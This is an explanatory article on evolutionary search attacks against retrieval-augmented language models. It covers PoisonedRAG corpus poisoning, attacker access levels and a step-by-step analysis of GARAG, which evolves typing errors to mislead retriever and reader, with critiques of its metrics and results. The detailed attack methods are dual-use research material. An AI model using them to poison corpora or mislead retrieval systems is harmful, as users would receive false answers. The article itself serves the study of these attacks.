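# Evolutionary search for document perturbations that mislead retrieval-augmented language models

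## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how evolutionary search can attack it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a collection of texts called the corpus. For each question, a retriever searches the corpus for a few relevant passages, and a language model, called the reader, writes an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Its main attraction is that an operator can update the system by changing the corpus, without retraining any model. This also means that anyone else who can change the corpus may be able to change the system's answers.

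Evolutionary search is one way to find changes to a text that lead the system to a wrong or useless answer. Researchers call these changes perturbations, whether they are a single typo or a complete rewrite. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate texts, usually passages, then alters and recombines them, scores each one against the system under attack, and keeps the best-scoring ones. The score measures how far a passage pushes the system towards such an answer.

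### One question through the system

Take the question "When did the Forth Bridge open?" and a corpus drawn from Wikipedia. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the articles into short passages, and an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, computes a vector for each passage. Lewis and colleagues cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. When the question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores every passage by

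s(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_D(d),

the dot product of the question's vector and the passage's vector. Some systems use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, and some use one encoder for both kinds of text. Training brings questions close to the passages that answer them, so a passage can score well without sharing many words with the question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared this approach with BM25, a standard formula based on word overlap, and reported accuracy 9 to 19 percentage points higher when they looked at the first 20 passages.

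The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten. The system combines them with the question and some fixed instructions, and the reader writes its answer from the combined text. A passage that ranks even just below the cut-off has no influence on the answer. The reader can also draw on what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. An adversarial passage must therefore rank high enough to be retrieved, and then influence the answer despite the other retrieved passages and what the reader learned in training.

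Deployed systems have more parts than the plain two-step pipeline. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages, including a reranking step that sorts the retrieved candidates again before they reach the reader. An adversarial passage must also rank well at this step, which experiments on the two-step pipeline don't test.

### Why one passage must do two things

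A planted text does harm only if the retriever returns it for the question and the reader then follows it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and tested what happens when a text meets only one of them. They planted five texts for each target question in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, and the retriever returned five passages. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the reply contained a false answer they had chosen beforehand. The table gives the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted, followed by the ASR, on three question sets with Google's PaLM 2 as the reader.

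| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself, repeated | 1.00 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| A false passage | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.57 |
| The question followed by a false passage | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.91 |

Copies of the question match it exactly, so they fill all five places, but they contain no false answer for the reader to repeat. False passages by themselves took on average 2.4 of the five places on Natural Questions and misled the reader on 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA they evidently resembled the questions closely enough to meet the retrieval condition without any addition. The headline figures in the bottom row are less informative about readers than they look, because planted texts filled nearly all five places and left the reader hardly any true evidence to weigh. The 69% in the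 middle row is more informative because true and false passages were about equally common there.

The two conditions can also conflict, because words that bring a passage closer to the question may weaken its effect on the reader, and vice versa. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, first tried to train adversarial passages with a single loss covering the whole pipeline. The loss oscillated, and both the retrieval rate and the rate of harmful answers stayed low, so they split each text into parts optimised for the retriever and parts optimised for the reader. The title refers to a case that needed no optimisation, in which Google's AI search answer recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, based on a prank post on Reddit.

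The two conditions change slightly when the attacker alters a true passage. The altered version must score high enough in retrieval to displace the original, and the language model reading it must miss the correct answer, even if the text still contains it. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) presents GARAG, an attack that searches for typing errors that meet both conditions.

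### What the attacker can write, see and know

Attacks differ in the access to the corpus that they require. An attacker needs editing rights over a passage's source to alter it, although experiments that alter passages can also represent accidental damage from typing and document processing. Researchers more often assume that the attacker adds new passages, which they call corpus poisoning. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) treats an attacker who can insert passages but not read or delete any as the realistic case, because a system that collects its corpus from public websites takes in what strangers write there. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Attacks also differ in how many texts they insert. PoisonedRAG uses five per question, while *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented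 Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026) allow one. *ToxicRAG* leaves open whether a particular deployment would allow even one insertion, and the same uncertainty applies to any experiment in which the researchers put the text into the index themselves.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. This access is more plausible for retrievers than for readers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for example, ships with a publicly available retriever by default. An attacker without the weights has black-box access, which covers several levels. The attacker may be able to obtain the retriever's vectors, its similarity scores, or the probabilities that the reader assigns to possible answers. At lower levels, the attacker sees only the final answer text, or no output at all.

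Papers use "black-box" for different points on this scale. In *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), a black-box adversary sends questions and reads the replies. In Zou and colleagues' work, a black-box attacker cannot query the retriever or the reader. Cho and colleagues describe GARAG as black-box, but its search uses every candidate's relevance score and the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. Tran and colleagues would call such intermediate access gray-box. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) class GARAG among the attacks that depend on retriever outputs and argue that this dependence makes them less of a threat to closed commercial systems. An attacker without this access can run the search on surrogate models, but the experiment then has to show that the result transfers to the target.

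Knowledge of the question matters about as much as knowledge of the model. An attacker who has the exact wording can use a search to fit the passage to it, while one who knows only the topic needs a passage that ranks well for questions nobody has asked yet. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on fixed, known targets from attacks that seek an aggregate effect over unknown ones. They place 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey in the second group, which includes attacks meant to extract private texts. Attackers also differ in the answer they want. Some want a particular falsehood, others accept any wrong answer, and others want the system to refuse or say nothing useful. Causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a chosen one, so success rates from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable.

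### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The commonest form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm. Suppose the corpus contains the passage "The bridge opened to trains in March 1890", and the attacker may replace three of its words, each by one of two alternatives: "bridge" by "crossing" or "viaduct", "opened" by "launched" or "started", "trains" by "railways" or "locomotives". The date has to stay. Asked when the bridge opened, the reader gives "1890" a probability of 0.90. (The figures in this example are invented.)

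The algorithm begins with an initial population of a few random variants. In this example there are four, each with one word changed, to "crossing", "launched", "railways" or "viaduct". A fitness function then scores each variant. Fitness is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer, so the original would score 0.10, and the four variants score 0.15, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.20.

In the selection step, the algorithm draws pairs of parents with probability proportional to their fitness, so the "launched" variant gets 39% of the draws and the "viaduct" variant gets 26%. It still draws weak candidates occasionally, which keeps some variety in the population. Crossover then makes a child by taking each word at random from one of the two parents. One possible child is "The viaduct launched to trains in March 1890", with a fitness of 0.45. Mutation makes a further random change, such as replacing "trains"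 with "locomotives", which raises the fitness to 0.55. The algorithm fills a new generation with such children, usually keeps the best old candidate unchanged, and repeats. The run ends when the reader gives an answer other than 1890, or after a fixed number of generations.

The small example also shows why an attack on a RAG system needs a fitness function that covers retrieval as well as the reader's output. The child has lost "bridge" and "opened", the words that tied it to the question, and may have dropped out of the top k. A search can combine a retrieval score and a reader score in a weighted sum, or it can keep them separate and retain the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate dominates under the chosen rule. A mutation may introduce a typing error or a synonym, or a language model may rewrite whole passages, as in the later attack DEJA.

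If a passage has three replaceable words with two alternatives each, there are only 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 altered versions, and an attacker could try them all. In general, W replaceable words with T alternatives each give (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, which is about 5 × 10^47 for 50 words with 8 alternatives each.

Genetic algorithms suit this kind of search space because they need only a score for each candidate. An attacker outside the model has no smooth gradient to follow, since text changes in whole characters or words, the retriever cuts its list off at rank k, and the reader outputs a string. The scores do need to be graded, because if the attacker sees only the final answer, most candidates in an early population look equally bad and selection cannot favor the better ones. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) addresses this problem for text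 classifiers when the attacker sees only the predicted label. Its method replaces words at random until the label changes, restores as many of the original words as it can without losing the error, and then starts the genetic algorithm from that text.

### Alzantot and colleagues, 2018

Evolutionary attacks on RAG grew out of earlier attacks on text classifiers. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used evolutionary search to choose word substitutions for attacking two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether one sentence follows from another. The attacker could submit texts and see the predicted label and its confidence score.

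Their mutation step picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds up to eight close neighbours in a word-vector space where synonyms are near each other. It uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding sentence, then greedily picks the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The population held 60 texts, a run lasted at most 20 generations, and the attack could change at most 20% of the words for reviews and 25% for the sentence task.

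Within those limits, the attack changed the classifiers' predictions on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the sentence pairs, all of which had been classified correctly before. It replaced an average of 14.7% and 23% of the words, respectively. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on sentence pairs to length, since the sentences that the attack could change averaged nine words, while the reviews had up to 100. RAG passages are about as long as the reviews, so a search has many words it could change. When 20 volunteers labelled altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Adding 1,000 altered reviews to the training data for a new classifier did not make it more resistant to the attack.

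The attacked models were far weaker than any current reader model, so the 97% success rate is weak evidence about language models today. When Alzantot and colleagues applied their mutation step greedily to a single text, success on reviews fell from 97% to 52%, and they credited the difference to population-based search. That comparison also needs some care, because the single-text baseline still picked its words at random.

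### What the search costs

With the 2018 settings, attacking one text takes about 4,800 queries (60 candidates, four trial words each, over 20 generations), before any separate fitness evaluations. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) counted the queries needed to attack BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained as a classifier, and gave every search algorithm the same permitted substitutions. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 516 to 1,670 queries for short film reviews and 5,098 to 11,015 for longer Yelp reviews, depending on the set of substitutions.

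The genetic algorithm's extra queries did not always improve its success rate much. In one comparison on Yelp, it succeeded on 37.6% of the texts with 5,098 queries each, while a plain greedy search, which tried every word and kept the best replacement, succeeded on 39.5% with 810. Particle swarm optimisation, another population method, reached 47.2% but used more than 20,000 queries. A population method can therefore find errors that a greedy search misses, but the 2018 genetic algorithm mostly did not, and its advantage over the random-order baseline does not extend to a better greedy search.

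The computation required for the search matters more when attacking a RAG system, because encoding a candidate passage takes little compute but every reader score requires running a large language model. Cho and colleagues argue for a genetic algorithm because methods that rank words by importance rely on a single target model, whereas a RAG attack has two models and two objectives. The argument has some merit, but one could also rank words by a weighted sum of the two scores. Experiments are still needed to determine whether using a population justifies the extra computation.

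### Two points of comparison

HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) is the standard gradient-guided alternative. It represents each character as a row of zeros with a single one at the character's place in the alphabet, so swapping character a for character b moves the one. To estimate how a swap would change the model's loss, HotFlip takes the derivative of the loss at b minus the derivative at a. One forward and one backward pass through the model are therefore enough to rank every possible swap at every position, whereas a black-box attacker would have to query the model for each swap. HotFlip combines several swaps using beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each step. Against a news classifier, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average to cause an error. The same method works on words, but when the replacements had to preserve meaning, it found only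 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Attacks on RAG replace the loss with the similarity between passage and question, and swap tokens (the words and word fragments that the models process) until the passage ranks high. HotFlip shows that gradients can guide changes to discrete text, which qualifies a common justification for evolutionary search. Outside attackers still have a reason to use evolutionary search, because they lack access to the gradients. Text produced by HotFlip usually looks odd, since the token that most raises a score need not make sense in context.

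PoisonedRAG (results in the table above) involves almost no search. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer and has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports the answer. The attacker then checks that a model given only this passage repeats the false answer, and generates another passage if it does not. The black-box version only adds the question to the front of the passage. The white-box version also adjusts the added question with HotFlip, which takes about 26 seconds per text and gains little. Both versions reached an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions with PaLM 2, and on HotpotQA the black-box version did better, at 99% against 94%. Zou and colleagues needed between 1.2 and 2.7 language-model queries per text on average, and the black-box version's ASR was at least 88% across eight reader models, all from 2023 or earlier.

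These figures are hard for evolutionary attacks to beat. An attacker who can add several passages, knows the question and does not mind leaving traces has little reason to run hundreds or thousands of queries to evolve a population. Search is justified only when the attacker faces tighter constraints. Chen and colleagues point out that a passage with the user's question pasted in front is conspicuous, and that real attackers seldom know the exact question. A search can work without the pasted question, target questions nobody has asked yet, or introduce only small errors into an otherwise true passage.

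## How GARAG evolves typing errors against retriever and reader together

GARAG (Genetic Attack on RAG) works on one question and one passage at a time. Cho and colleagues start with a question q, a passage d from the retriever's top 100 for q, and a correct answer a that the reader produces with d as its only passage. The search then misspells some of the words in d to find a version, d′, that the retriever scores higher than d and from which the reader no longer produces a.

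GARAG introduces typing errors into a passage, whereas PoisonedRAG introduces a false claim. A typing error can accidentally change the meaning, as when losing two letters turns "unopened" into "opened", but most altered passages keep the original content with worse spelling. When the reader gives a wrong answer, it has therefore usually failed to use correct information that was still in the passage.

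### The permitted errors

GARAG picks one of four operations at random for each word it alters. Cho and colleagues took these operations from Zéroe, a 2020 benchmark of low-level text errors. The misspellings of "bridge" in the table are only illustrations.

| Operation | What it does | Limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Mixes up letters within part of a word | Words of more than three letters | brigde |
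| Truncation | Removes letters from the beginning or end | Words of more than three letters, at most three removed | bridg |
| Keyboard typo | Replaces a letter with its neighbour on an English keyboard | One letter per word | bridhe |
| Natural typo | Applies a common human error found in Wikipedia's edit history | Includes phonetic errors, omissions and wrong word forms | brige |

The search never alters the words of the correct answer. If the answer is "1890", that year stays intact in every version of the passage, and a patient reader could still find it. Ordinary typing errors can fall on the answer too, so this rule makes the attacker's task harder than it would be if errors could fall anywhere.

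The rule does not protect the words that connect the answer to the question. A passage on the Forth Bridge might give both the year construction began and the year the bridge opened. If the errors damage "opened" but not "construction", both years are still legible, but the reader has less evidence about which one answers the question. The search can concentrate errors on such words if doing so lowers the probability of the right answer.

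### The two objectives

GARAG scores each altered passage with two ratios, and lower values are better for the attacker:

L_RSR(d′) = exp r(d, q) / exp r(d′, q)

L_GPR(d′) = p(a | d′, q) / p(a | d, q)

RSR stands for relevance score ratio and GPR for generation probability ratio. Here, r is the retriever's dot-product score, and p is the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer. Cho and colleagues describe both ratios in their prose with the numerator and denominator swapped. Their formulas fit their statement that values below 1 favour the attack, so the formulas are the ones to follow.

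The exponentials in L_RSR keep the ratio positive, since a dot product can be negative. They also make the ratio depend only on the difference between the two scores, because L_RSR equals exp(r(d, q) − r(d′, q)). If the original passage scores 1.5 and the altered one 1.6, then L_RSR is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. It falls below 1 exactly when the altered passage has the higher score. How far below 1 it falls depends on the scale of the retriever's scores, so only the threshold of 1 has the same meaning for every retriever. If a retriever's scores commonly differ by several points, a gain of 3 already gives about 0.05.

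Spelling mistakes can bring a passage closer to a question. One possible reason is that the passage's vector usually also reflects words unrelated to the question. Errors in those words could weaken their influence and give the relevant words more. The search doesn't depend on this explanation, since it only needs to compute each version's score.

The reader's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens. If it splits "1890" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.95, the answer's probability is 0.90. Suppose the typing errors reduce this to 0.63. L_GPR is then 0.63/0.90 = 0.70, a clear improvement for the attacker, but the reader still puts most of its probability on the right year. With a starting probability of 0.90, L_GPR would have to fall below 0.56 for the correct answer's probability to drop below 0.5.

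The probability is also for one exact string, so it falls if the reader becomes more likely to answer in a full sentence, even one that contains the right year. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a value below 1 does not guarantee a wrong answer, though they found that wrong answers were more common at lower values. The objective is still useful for a search because it rewards small steps towards an error long before the answer changes. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025), a later attack, similarly targets both components, using cosine similarity for the retriever and lowering the reader's likelihood of giving the correct answer.

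### The four zones

On a plot with the two ratios as axes, the unaltered passage lies at (1, 1), and the threshold of 1 divides the plot into four zones. In the safety zone, neither ratio is below 1. In the retrieval error zone, only L_RSR is below 1, so the altered passage outscores the original but the reader is no less likely to give the correct answer. In the grounding error zone, only the other ratio is below 1, so the correct answer has become less likely but the retriever prefers the original passage. The goal of the search is to reach the holistic error zone, where both ratios are below 1. The attack success rates of around 70% that Cho and colleagues report are shares of passages in this zone.

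The zones' names sound more serious than their definitions. A passage can fall in the holistic error zone when its score has risen slightly and the probability of the correct answer has dropped from 0.90 to 0.89, changes that may not affect what a user sees.

L_RSR compares the altered passage only with its own original, so how well it represents retrieval depends on whether the original stays in the corpus and how highly it ranked. If the altered passage replaces the original, the threshold is stricter than an attacker needs, because a passage that ranked first could lose some relevance and still be among the five that the reader receives. If the attacker adds the altered passage alongside the original, the threshold ensures only that the altered copy ranks above the original. The retriever may return both, which also gives the reader a clean copy. If the original ranked 80th, a slightly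 higher score still leaves the altered version far outside the top five. Cho and colleagues note that the ratio does not capture a passage's actual rank, and they measured retrieval over the whole corpus separately.

### How a new generation arises

GARAG is based on NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. Deb, Pratap and colleagues designed NSGA-II to find many different trade-offs between the objectives in a single run (*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, 2002). GARAG keeps its selection method and adds crossover and mutation steps suited to typing errors.

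The search begins with 25 altered copies of the passage, each with typing errors in a random 20% of its words.

In each iteration, GARAG selects ten pairs of parents from the population. Crossover swaps errors between paired parents but ignores words that are misspelled in both. For example, if one parent has an error in "trains" and the other in "March", the first parent's child may have the error in "March" and the second's the error in "trains". Two random copies with 20 errors each share about four misspelled positions on average, so each has about 16 errors that the other lacks. The crossover rate of 0.2 applies to these, so each parent passes about three errors to the other's child.

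Mutation then changes each child further. The mutation rate of 0.4 applies to the number of misspelled words, so in a passage with 20 errors, the search restores eight misspelled words to their original form and introduces errors into eight clean words. Because the total stays at 20, an attacker would have to repeat the search with a different error rate to find out whether ten errors would work better.

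This is a high rate of mutation. Suppose three errors mislead the reader only when they occur together. The chance that all three survive one mutation is (12 × 11 × 10) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 19%, before counting losses during crossover, so most children lose the combination. But GARAG selects the next generation from both parents and children, so a good parent can remain in the population unchanged while the search tries variations on it.

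Large mutations can also help a search escape a region where every small change makes the solution worse. Deb and colleagues saw this on a test problem with very many local optima. NSGA-II got stuck short of the best solutions with its standard settings, but reached them after they allowed wider mutations. That problem had ten continuous variables and no text, so the result shows only that a high mutation rate can be reasonable. Cho and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words and the number of iterations, but did not isolate the effect of the mutation rate or of crossover.

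### Non-dominated sorting and crowding distance

After mutation, GARAG combines the parents and children into one pool and keeps 25 of them. Because each passage has two fitness values, GARAG needs a rule for comparing a passage that does well in retrieval with one that does more to mislead the reader.

NSGA-II sorts candidates into fronts by dominance. In the standard definition, one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front, which is the Pareto front of the pool. The algorithm sets these aside, forms the second front from the non-dominated candidates among the rest, and repeats until every candidate is in a front.

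Deb and colleagues developed a faster way to do this sorting. For every candidate, their algorithm records how many others dominate it and which ones it dominates. After identifying the first front, it subtracts those candidates from the counts of the ones they dominate, and any candidate whose count reaches zero belongs to the next front. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the population size, whereas in a direct implementation it could grow with the cube. This matters for large populations, but GARAG's pool contains at most 45 passages if each pair of parents has two children, so there are only 990 pairs of passages to compare.

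Within a front, NSGA-II prefers candidates with few others nearby. To compute a candidate's crowding distance, it sorts the front by one objective and divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbours by the objective's full range. It does the same for the other objective and adds the results. Candidates at either end of the sorted list have only one neighbour, so the algorithm gives them an infinite distance, which always ranks them first within their front. NSGA-II fills the next generation with whole fronts in order until one no longer fits, then fills the remaining places with the members of that front that have the largest crowding distances.

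Take five altered passages with invented scores, all competing for survival:

| Passage | L_RSR | L_GPR | Zone | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | Holistic error | 1 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | Holistic error | 1 | 1.35 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | Holistic error | 2 | Infinite (alone in its front) |
| D | 0.60 | 1.20 | Retrieval error | 1 | Infinite |
| E | 1.10 | 0.40 | Grounding error | 1 | Infinite |

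A and B each have lower values than C on both objectives, which puts C in the second front. None of the other four dominates another, because in any pair, the one with the lower L_RSR has the higher L_GPR.

The first front, sorted by L_RSR, is D, B, A, E, with values from 0.60 to 1.10, a range of 0.50. A's neighbours are B and E, so its first term is (1.10 − 0.70) / 0.50 = 0.80. The same front, sorted by L_GPR, is E, A, B, D, with a range of 0.80. A's neighbours are again B and E, so its second term is (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.80 = 0.50, and its total is 1.30. B's two terms are (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.50 = 0.60 and (1.20 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.75, which add up to 1.35. D and E are at the ends of both lists.

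The complete order is therefore D and E tied for first, then B, A and C. If only two passages could survive, the search would keep D and E, each of which fails one of the attack's two objectives, and discard all three passages in the holistic error zone. If four could survive, it would discard only C, even though C meets both objectives.

This order makes some sense while the search is still running. D contains errors that raise the passage's relevance, E contains errors that mislead the reader, and crossover might produce a child with both kinds. A population of only compromises like A and B might have less to recombine. But GARAG exchanges about three errors per child and then replaces eight, so the errors that made D and E useful may not often end up in the same child.

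Cho and colleagues define dominance more strictly than usual, requiring a passage to be better on both objectives to dominate another. The difference matters only when two candidates have exactly the same value on one objective. A sixth passage at (0.70, 0.90) would fall to the second front under the standard rule, because B matches it on L_RSR and beats it on L_GPR. Under GARAG's rule it would stay in the first front, since no passage beats it on both. The two scores are continuous, so exact ties should be rare and the stricter rule probably has little effect on the published results.

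The GARAG paper describes the front less accurately, saying that every passage in it must have lower values on all objectives than those in any other set. In the example, D is in the first front even though its L_GPR of 1.20 is higher than the 0.90 of C, which is in the second. The sorting procedure requires only that no other passage dominates D.

### Choosing the final passage

NSGA-II normally returns the whole Pareto front for the user to choose from. Deb and colleagues point out that no Pareto-optimal solution is better than another without further information. GARAG must return a single passage, and its pseudocode takes the first in the sorted list. After each iteration, the reader answers the question from that passage alone. If the answer is wrong and L_RSR is below 1, the search stops and returns the passage. Otherwise it continues for up to 25 iterations, then returns the top passage.

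The top-ranked passage is always at one end of the front, because the ends have infinite crowding distance. In the example it would be D or E, and the pseudocode does not specify how to break the tie. E cannot stop the search, since its L_RSR is above 1. D meets the retrieval condition, but it makes the reader assign the correct answer a higher probability than the original passage did, so the reader will probably answer correctly. A or B might already produce a wrong answer, but the search would not detect it, because it tests the reader's answer only on the top passage. If this were the last iteration, the run would return D or E and count as a failure, even though three passages in its population met the criterion for success.

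The problem disappears once the whole front lies within the holistic error zone, since its ends then lie there too. Cho and colleagues plotted one population over successive iterations and found that it moved towards that zone, so many runs may get that far. The rule could still spoil runs that get only part of the way. If the implementation follows the pseudocode exactly, the published success rates may understate how often the search found a suitable passage. The code that Cho and colleagues released for GARAG may choose the final passage differently.

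GARAG could fix this by adopting the definition of dominance that Deb and colleagues used in the 2002 paper to extend NSGA-II to problems with constraints. Under this definition, a candidate that satisfies every constraint dominates any candidate that does not, and between two that violate constraints, the one with the smaller total violation dominates. GARAG's constraints would be that both ratios must be below 1. In the example, A and B would then share the first front and C would be in the second. E, which misses by 0.10, would come next, and D, which misses by 0.20, would be last.

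A and B would still be tied, since they are now the two ends of a two-member front. The usual ways of combining two scores disagree on which is better. Their sums are equal at 1.50, but A has the smaller product (0.54 against 0.56) and B is closer to the origin of the plot (1.06 against 1.08). A seems the better choice for this attack, because once a passage outscores the original, more relevance does not necessarily help, whereas a lower L_GPR makes a wrong answer more likely. The search could also have the reader answer from every passage in the zone, which would take at most 25 extra answers if done once at the end of a run.

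The stopping rule also differs from the definition of the holistic error zone because it doesn't require L_GPR to be below 1. When the reader gives a wrong answer, the probability of the right one has usually fallen, but not always. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.45 with the original passage, more than any alternative. With the altered passage, it rises to 0.48, but a wrong answer rises to 0.50. The search stops because the reader now gives the wrong answer, although L_GPR is 1.07. Under the zone's definition, this attack fails, while the earlier example, which lowered the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.89, succeeds.

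### The number of evaluations

A full run scores 25 altered passages, then adds 10 or 20 children in each of 25 iterations, depending on whether each pair of parents has one child or two. It therefore evaluates 275 to 525 altered passages, plus the original. Each evaluation requires encoding the passage and running the reader once to get the probability of the correct answer. The reader also generates up to 25 complete answers for the stopping test. The pseudocode rescores the entire pool in every iteration, which would take 875 to 1,125 evaluations, but an implementation can avoid this by storing earlier scores.

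Cho and colleagues used 1,000 combinations of question, passage and answer. Testing one retriever and one reader on all of them would take between 275,000 and 525,000 reader evaluations if no run stopped early. This is feasible on a research cluster with the open models they mainly used, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters. The operator of a commercial service might notice so many similar requests.

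GARAG's search is short compared with other uses of NSGA-II. Its limit of 525 evaluations is about 2% of the 25,000 that Deb and colleagues allowed for each of their standard test problems, with a population of 100, although each of their evaluations only computed a simple formula. GARAG's goal is also much easier, since it needs one passage in a particular zone rather than an even spread of solutions along the Pareto-optimal front.

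That difference weakens the case for a multi-objective algorithm. One could minimise a weighted sum of the two ratios, or minimise L_GPR alone among passages whose L_RSR is below 1. A weighted sum would need new weights for each retriever, because the scale of L_RSR depends on the scale of the retriever's scores. Non-dominated sorting avoids this because it uses only the order of the values on each objective, though crowding distance does depend on their spacing. The fixed threshold needs no weights either and would fit the attack's aim more directly, but few passages might meet it early in a run. The constrained version of NSGA-II would handle that by preferring the passages closest to the threshold.

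Each GARAG search perturbs one passage for one question. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), which also uses a genetic algorithm, contrasts this with its own aim of affecting many questions at once.

### What the attacker must be able to measure

GARAG counts as a black-box attack, but it needs the probability of the correct answer for every passage it tries, even when the reader would give a different answer. An interface that reports probabilities only for the words the reader writes would stop supplying this number just as the attack began to work, and one that returns only plain text would never supply it. Cho and colleagues also ran GARAG on GPT-3.5, reasoning that the method requires only a model's outputs, but the search as they define it requires those outputs to include the probability of the correct answer.

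An attacker who sees only text could replace L_GPR with a test of whether the answer is correct. Every passage would then have the same value on that objective until one produced a wrong answer, and GARAG's strict definition of dominance would seriously hinder the search. That definition requires one passage to be better than another on both objectives, so no passage could dominate, and the whole population would fall into a single front regardless of retrieval scores. Under the standard definition, the passage with the higher relevance would dominate, so the search could keep improving retrieval until a wrong answer appeared.

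## What GARAG's experiments found and what its success rate measures

Cho and colleagues tested GARAG on three standard question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They sampled 1,000 combinations of question, passage and correct answer, and attacked every pairing of two retrievers and five readers. The retrievers were DPR, which Karpukhin and colleagues trained on questions paired with passages that answer them, and Contriever, which was trained without such pairs. The readers were Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral with 7 billion. All five readers date from 2023, so the results don't show how well the attack works on current models.

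Each reader received a single passage and a request to answer in a very short phrase. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of replies identical to a correct answer, and accuracy (Acc) is the percentage that contain one. Both are 100 before the attack because Cho and colleagues tested each reader only on combinations of question and passage that it had already answered correctly. Different readers may therefore have faced different questions.

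When the search failed to bring both of GARAG's ratios below 1, the reader received the original passage. EM can therefore fall only in cases that count as successes, and dividing the EM points lost by the success rate gives the share of successes that changed the answer. The retriever affects these scores only by helping to decide which version of the passage the reader sees. Cho and colleagues call the scores "end-to-end", but computing them does not involve searching the corpus.

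The calculation assumes that a reader always gives the same reply to the same prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) checked this for another system by running 147 pairs of identical prompts, with a little randomness in how the reader chose its words. The two replies matched word for word in 88.4% of the pairs, and only one pair differed in whether the answer was correct. Every reply in GARAG's test was correct at the start, so such variation could only lower the scores. EM would also penalise a harmless change of wording. If Cho and colleagues' readers varied in this way, a small part of the measured loss would have occurred without any attack.

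### Success rates and wrong answers

The success rate in the table is the percentage of combinations for which the search found a passage with both ratios below 1. The last column is the fall in Acc divided by this rate, which gives the share of successes in which the reply no longer contained a correct answer. The other figures are Cho and colleagues' averages over the three question sets.

| Retriever | Reader | Success rate | EM | Acc | Successes without a correct answer |
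|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Llama 2 7B | 70.1 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 27% |
| DPR | Llama 2 13B | 70.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 18% |
| DPR | Vicuna 7B | 69.8 | 57.2 | 79.3 | 30% |
| DPR | Vicuna 13B | 70.8 | 58.4 | 83.2 | 24% |
| DPR | Mistral 7B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 5% |
| Contriever | Llama 2 7B | 76.6 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 27% |
| Contriever | Llama 2 13B | 74.2 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 17% |
| Contriever | Vicuna 7B | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.9 | 31% |
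| Contriever | Vicuna 13B | 74.7 | 53.5 | 79.5 | 27% |
| Contriever | Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 63.1 | 95.3 | 6% |

Averaged over the ten pairings, the attack succeeded in 72.6% of cases, but exact match (EM) fell by only 33.1 points and accuracy (Acc) by 15.4. Fewer than half of the successful attacks changed the reply enough to break an exact match, and about one in five removed the correct answer from the reply.

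Most of Cho and colleagues' further tests used Natural Questions with Contriever and Llama 2 7B. In that setup, the attack had a success rate of 77.5% and lowered EM by 29.9 points, to 70.1, or about 0.39 points for each point of success. The drop in EM is smaller than the success rate because a success only requires the correct answer to become less likely.

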